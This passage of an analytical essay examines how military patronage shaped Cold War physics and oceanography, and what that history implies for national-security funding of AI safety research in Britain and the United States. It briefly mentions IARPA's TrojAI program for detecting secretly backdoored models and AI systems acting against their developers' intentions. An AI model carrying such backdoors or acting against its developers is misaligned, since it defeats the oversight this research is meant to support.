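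Of all the effects of military patronage, secrecy is the one for which a critic can most easily supply a baseline. The Navy restricted who could see much of the data that oceanographers collected, and limited security clearances to American citizens. Oreskes found that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, because scientists couldn't discuss the relevant measurements openly. Some scientists got around the rules by publishing maps that showed the seafloor's general shape but not the details. Because the measurements already existed, we only have to imagine that more scientists could read them, not that the Navy or its budget was different.

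Oreskes also found a serious problem with asking scientists what they wanted. Oceanographers liked to say that they had painted their projects blue, meaning that they had presented pure research as naval research to get the money. She thinks many of them did the opposite and later presented naval research as pure research. Her main example is the submersible *Alvin*, famous for its part in the discovery of hot springs on the ocean floor and the animals around them. In the usual story, scientists wanted *Alvin* for exploration, and most histories leave out its first three years. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Navy wanted it for jobs such as salvaging sunken submarines and used it for strategic missions during those years, and oceanographers at first showed no interest in it.

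Watkins and Ohnesorge give several possible reasons, including self-delusion, a wish to look trustworthy, and a sincere anticommunism that made the Navy's priorities seem natural. This is close to what Forman claimed about physicists, and Oreskes could check the scientists' memories against documents. The oceanographers' case should make us more careful with the recollections of Townes and other laser pioneers, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Oceanographers had one patron for decades, while physicists in the 1950s could often choose among the Navy, the Air Force, the AEC and the NSF. A physicist who disliked one sponsor's interests could sometimes find another, so we shouldn't assume the effect on physics was as large.

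### Wartime research and later patents

In *America, Jump-started*, the economists Gross and Sampat (2020) examined whether the large, temporary research program funded by Vannevar Bush's wartime office changed what Americans invented afterward. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share and nearly twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

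Their method combines three of the baselines. They compare patents before and after the war, in the United States and in Britain and France, and in technologies that the office funded heavily and technologies that it didn't fund. In words, the estimated effect is

(American change − foreign change) in funded technologies
− (American change − foreign change) in unfunded technologies

Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the others. For example, American patenting would have pulled ahead of Britain's and France's even without the funding, because the war damaged both countries. But this should have happened in unfunded technologies too, so comparing funded technologies with unfunded ones, as in the second line, removes the effect.

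In the most heavily funded quarter of technologies, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970, with the main gains in electronics and communications. The office had chosen projects mostly for their value in winning the war. It doesn't seem to have simply picked fields in which Americans were already pulling ahead, since American and foreign patenting in the heavily funded technologies had followed similar trends before the war.

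Gross and Sampat also compared places within the United States. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT had its radar laboratory, inventors produced nearly 30 times as many electronics patents during the war as before it. The number fell almost to its prewar level when the war ended, then rose to ten times that level by 1960. Across the country, the places and technologies with the most wartime research were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year by 1970 than those without any. Continued federal research money helped, but it doesn't explain most of this growth. Gross and Sampat think that companies and inventors gathered where the wartime work had been and then benefited from being near each other.

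This is the best quantitative evidence that military research can redirect a country's inventors for decades. But it dates the change to the Second World War, which weakens the case that Cold War contracts caused it. If a few years of wartime funding were enough to start the growth around MIT, much of the turn toward electronics might have happened even without the Office of Naval Research.

We can't go much further than that, because the evidence about later federal money comes from comparing American counties. That comparison explains why Middlesex County did better than other places, but the whole country may still have moved toward electronics partly because of Cold War spending. The armed services also bought enormous amounts of electronic equipment, and a company could patent an improvement to a radar set without a research contract. Patents are a poor measure of physics in any case.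 Physicists don't patent measurements of the hydrogen atom, so patents could have shifted toward electronics without any change in what physics professors studied.

### Hacking on the form of knowledge

All these comparisons treat research as a choice among known subjects. Hacking compared this to ordering from a menu. A country that orders weapons today can order a cure for the pollution of the Great Lakes tomorrow from the same menu. He worried that research might also change the menu. Scientists who spend decades on one set of questions may lose the ability to think of others, and later funding could not then restore that ability.

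He called this the form of knowledge, as opposed to its content. He meant the statements that people at a given time can regard as possibly true or false, along with their methods of finding out which. One of his examples is the atomic nucleus. He argued that the idea of an atom with a tiny, heavy center wasn't available to physicists in 1870, so they couldn't have rejected it, or asked for money to look for such a center.

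Instruments can change the form of a science. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid hydrogen in which fast particles leave trails of bubbles. Bubble chambers produced so many pictures that physicists needed teams of people, and later computers, to examine them, and laboratories had to agree on how to interpret them. Hacking thought that the device therefore determined which questions particle physicists asked. The first large chambers used equipment and technicians assembled in Colorado for an early design of the hydrogen bomb.

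Hacking took a more directly military example, missile accuracy, from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Judging accuracy takes more than checking whether a missile hits its target. A nuclear missile can miss by more than a conventional one and still destroy its target, and engineers have to judge a whole type of missile from a limited number of tests. Manufacturers and the armed services once used different measures, which ranked the same missiles differently. After they agreed on a standard, engineers designed missiles to meet it.

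Hacking's account of the laser is less convincing. He wrote that there was no "prior inner necessity" for anyone to discover it, that the military directed the choice of problem, and that the laser's success then pushed other questions aside. He also said the basic research behind it was done strictly on Defense Department contracts. But companies built the first working lasers with their own money. He may still be right that success with lasers drew attention away from other problems in molecular physics, but he didn't name any of those problems, as he would need to do to show this.

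This difficulty affects the whole argument, because if military research made certain questions unthinkable, nobody can list them or check whether they were lost. Hacking acknowledged that he was opening a debate, that most of his examples had no military origin, and that the idea of a form of knowledge might turn out to be empty. He also denied that anyone had planned such an effect.

A weaker version of his claim is easier to test. Some questions may stay thinkable but become so unfashionable that scientists take a long time to return to them. Scientists neglected the foundations of quantum mechanics, general relativity and the biology of the deep sea for long periods but later returned to each, so these questions had stayed thinkable. But these are also the cases we would expect to know about, because a question that nobody took up again would leave historians little to find.

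## What does the history imply for national-security funding of AI safety research?

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses a system or because the system acts against its developers' intentions. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how the models work inside, and look for ways to align them, which means making them do what people intend.

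Some governments now pay for AI safety research largely on national-security grounds, much as the American government paid for physics after 1945. Critics have compared AI research with Cold War science, but their comparisons were mostly about technology companies or weapons rather than safety.

### Public bodies and their budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which planned to spend £66 million on it in fiscal 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. HM Treasury promised another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that money covers the same four years, it raises the annual budget by half.

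The institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) announced its present name in February 2025. Its priorities are the risks of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and leads the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects in its first round, or about £450,000 each.

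The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five aims for it:

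- spreading AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list doesn't mention systems that act against their developers' intentions, though the center's staff could study them as part of secure deployment.

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026. NIST asked for $28 million for 2027 in its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

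Two other American agencies pay outside researchers for related work. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has run a program called TrojAI to detect models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. DARPA wants autonomous machines that soldiers can trust. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes DARPA's 2022 call for systems that could reliably carry out loosely specified tasks, including surveillance and command. This work uses the methods of safety research for a military purpose, so any estimate of what DARPA spends on AI safety depends on how "safety" is defined, just as estimates of spending on "basic" physics depended on how "basic" was defined.

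### Did the British institute change its subjects?

When the British government renamed the institute, it also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that the institute had originally dealt with weapons and loss of human control, and partly with misinformation and bias. The minister in charge, Peter Kyle, said its work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

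Outside experts were less sure. The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

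Kyle and his critics may both be right, because the government could rule out a subject the institute had done little work on. Kyle (2025) also told the chair of Parliament's science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. In that case the subject had moved to another office. To find out whether the research changed, someone would have to sort the institute's papers, grants and job advertisements from before and after February 2025 by topic, and check whether the department's other spending on bias rose. The new name alone is poor evidence that the research changed, for the same reason that the Navy's relevance statements were poor evidence.

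### Comparisons with Cold War science

The best-known comparison between AI research and Cold War science puts companies in the military's place. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, which a few large companies control. University researchers need these resources, so the companies can influence what those researchers study. Whittaker compares this to how the Cold War military shaped academic knowledge and punished dissenters. Her argument doesn't count against public funding as such. If she is right, government funding for independent research could weaken the companies' influence.

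Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. They found that even calls for basic research steered applicants toward military problems. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship invited "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but required that it relate to long-term national-security needs.

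They call the relationship "mutual enlistment" because influence ran both ways. In 2017 and 2018, military officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several funding calls barred applicants from using it. By the early 2020s, officials were treating its spread as inevitable, although they still listed its faults. The military also followed researchers on other techniques, which appeared in its calls shortly after academics had taken them up. The evidence fits Kevles's mutual-use view fairly well, although Widder and colleagues, like Forman, think that calling their work basic research helps scientists avoid seeing what they are part of.

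A call for proposals shows what an agency hoped to fund, but not what the winners did with the money. At Stanford in 1971, for example, professors and their military sponsors often described the same project in very different terms. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their study would be stronger if it also covered the contracts awarded. The study also covers military AI in general, so it's only indirect evidence about safety research.

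Matias's essay *Strange Stability* (2026) comes closest to discussing safety. It is about a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, the historian who traced nonlinear optics to missile defense. The book describes scientists who advised the government on nuclear weapons and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Matias, who studies the social effects of technology, thinks experts could make the word "stability" mean whatever they needed, and suspects that "safety" and "alignment" may be just as flexible. The British institute is some evidence for this, since its minister replaced "safety" with "security" and said the work was the same. Matias also admits that scientists who call for independent testing of AI, as he does, are asking for money too.

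### The case for security funding

The officials and politicians who defend security funding don't answer the comparison with the Cold War. Kyle argued that people would embrace AI faster if the government first made them safe. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress called research on interpretability, testing and security critical to keeping the American "edge" in AI. They argue that the research is useful to the state, but Forman never denied that physics was useful to the state.

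A better answer to the critics comes from the 1980s, when many scientists refused to take money from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Jack Ruina, who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, wrote in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that he was deeply concerned about the program's goals, but he urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research on it. On this view, an AI researcher who distrusts the security agencies should still defend a colleague's right to take their money. That is a good reason not to ban the funding, but it doesn't answer Forman, who worried about the combined effect of many such choices on a whole field.

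### What is different about AI

Companies build the leading AI models and do most of the spending, so no government has the position in AI that defense agencies had in physics in the early 1950s. A security agency that funds safety research therefore often gives researchers an alternative to company money. AI researchers may benefit from a choice of funders, as physicists did.

But the British programs also depend on the companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That is about a fifth of the first round's funding. The government's planned AI laboratory for biological threats will get £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A scientist there who wanted to publish something damaging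 about either company would have to consider that the company supplies the laboratory's models, even if security officials had no objection.

Safety may also be a security goal in itself. A safety researcher and a security official can want the same result for the same reason, whereas Townes and the Navy wanted short waves for different reasons. Neither the researcher nor the official wants a model to help a terrorist make a virus. Kyle's letter to Parliament also warned of dangers that could come "from the models themselves", which is the central concern of alignment research. Where the goals match this closely, the funder has little to distort. Its influence should appear in subjects where the goals differ, such as bias, surveillance, and the government's own use of AI in war.

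The baseline for judging the security agencies' influence is what would happen without their money. Most of this research would then probably depend on companies and philanthropists, or not be done at all.

### The choice of problems

None of these critics works out what each channel of influence in physics would imply for AI safety, so the predictions below are inferences from the physics history. They concern the future, since most of the funding is only a few years old.

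If security agencies steer research as the armed services did, scientists will learn a great deal about how outsiders could misuse AI and much less about harm done by the agencies, just as oceanographers learned little about what the Navy's noise did to whales. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, describes something similar in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, where she says that people use the idea of an arms race with China to avoid safety scrutiny of military AI. DARPA's interest in trustworthy machines is partial evidence against her, because an army doesn't want weapons that fail. But a weapon can work exactly as its owner intends and still kill civilians, and a military sponsor has less reason to pay for research on that.

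The Alignment Project is some evidence against the prediction. The institute launched it after the name change, and alignment has no obvious connection with fraud or cyberattacks. The project also allows a better test than any available for physics, where almost everyone had defense money. If its organizers kept reviewers' scores for each proposal, an investigator could compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one. The two groups should be similar, so any later difference in their research topics would probably be an effect of the money. Both groups may have changed their plans to suit the fund before they applied, which this comparison would miss, so the investigator would also have to look at their earlier work.

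### Training

The Alignment Project is much too small to fill classrooms the way military demand helped fill them in physics. If each project has two or three researchers, the first round would support fewer than 200 people.

Defense money already matters more in computer science as a whole. Carnegie Mellon University, which has a leading computer science school, got 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to its own 2023 figures. The fellowship that invited "blue sky" proposals also aimed to train students for the defense workforce. Widder and colleagues cite research on how the Pentagon changed the study of human language by computer. Pentagon officials at first funded this work patiently, but later began to judge it by benchmarks (standard tests with a score). This change affected the direction and culture of the whole field.

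Benchmarks appeal to busy supervisors just as standard calculations appealed to physics professors with sixty students. If security agencies pay for fast, measurable progress, students will probably become very good at raising scores. They will have less time to ask what the scores mean, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

Evidence for this would come from thesis topics, course materials and first jobs. It would have to cover students with other kinds of funding, because companies favor benchmarks too. If students on security grants and students on company grants write the same sort of thesis, the field's habits are a more likely cause than the security agencies. If most graduates in both groups join AI companies, those companies will influence what students want to learn more than any government does.

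### Secrecy

Secrecy would delay results in AI safety, as it did in plasma physics. It would also hide the most worrying test results, so published research would give too reassuring a picture. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the government's conclusions.

Something like this has happened in the United States, though apparently not because of classification. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the American center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials would soften the findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The center had also lost two directors since April, one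 of them within days of being hired. A small office with these problems might publish little for ordinary reasons, so the lack of publications isn't yet good evidence that national security is to blame.

The British institute, which has closer ties to the security services, publishes more. According to DSIT, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and published a report on trends in their abilities. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) describes an agreement between the two countries to share research findings, although findings shared with an ally aren't necessarily published. It would be useful to measure how many of the institute's tests lead to a public report, and whether models that did badly are less likely to get one.

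Some secrecy is reasonable. If a tester finds a way to make a model explain how to produce a pathogen, publishing the method would help people who want to make one. It is harder to settle who should decide what stays secret. In the 1970s a Stanford professor and his students made a breakthrough in encryption, which had been the government's domain. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that the National Security Agency feared publication would damage its intelligence work. The agency was right about its own interest, but the discovery could also protect ordinary people's privacy, and the agency was poorly placed to judge the interests of others. A security body that decides alone which AI results to release would have the same difficulty.

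### Dependence on one rationale

Particle physicists had relied on the Cold War to justify their budgets, and in 1993 they lost the Super Collider. At a Pentagon dinner that autumn, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told defense company executives to expect a lasting drop in military spending (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). AI safety researchers who justify their work only by national security could lose funding in the same way if the threat seems to fade.

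The American center is more exposed to this than the British institute. NIST asked for more money on the grounds that America needed "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the center's supporters in Congress also appealed to the country's lead. The same argument can be used against safety research even while the rivalry lasts. A test showing that an American model is dangerous may discourage foreign customers, and officials who want to beat China may decide that testing takes too long. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in the 1970s.

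British ministers cite security, public trust and economic growth as reasons for funding their institute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question in Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) presents the institute's work with the national-security community as a way to help AI deliver growth. Having several reasons protects the institute's budget better than it protects researchers who report bad news, because ministers who want growth have a reason to encourage people to use AI and could become reluctant to alarm them.

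Budgets will provide the clearest evidence. If relations with China improve and the American center's funding falls while other AI spending holds up, the center was depending on the rivalry. Researchers' behavior before any such cut would also be informative. Describing the same experiments in terms of competition with China would change only the wording, but if researchers drop questions that they can't describe that way, national-security funding is affecting the research itself.
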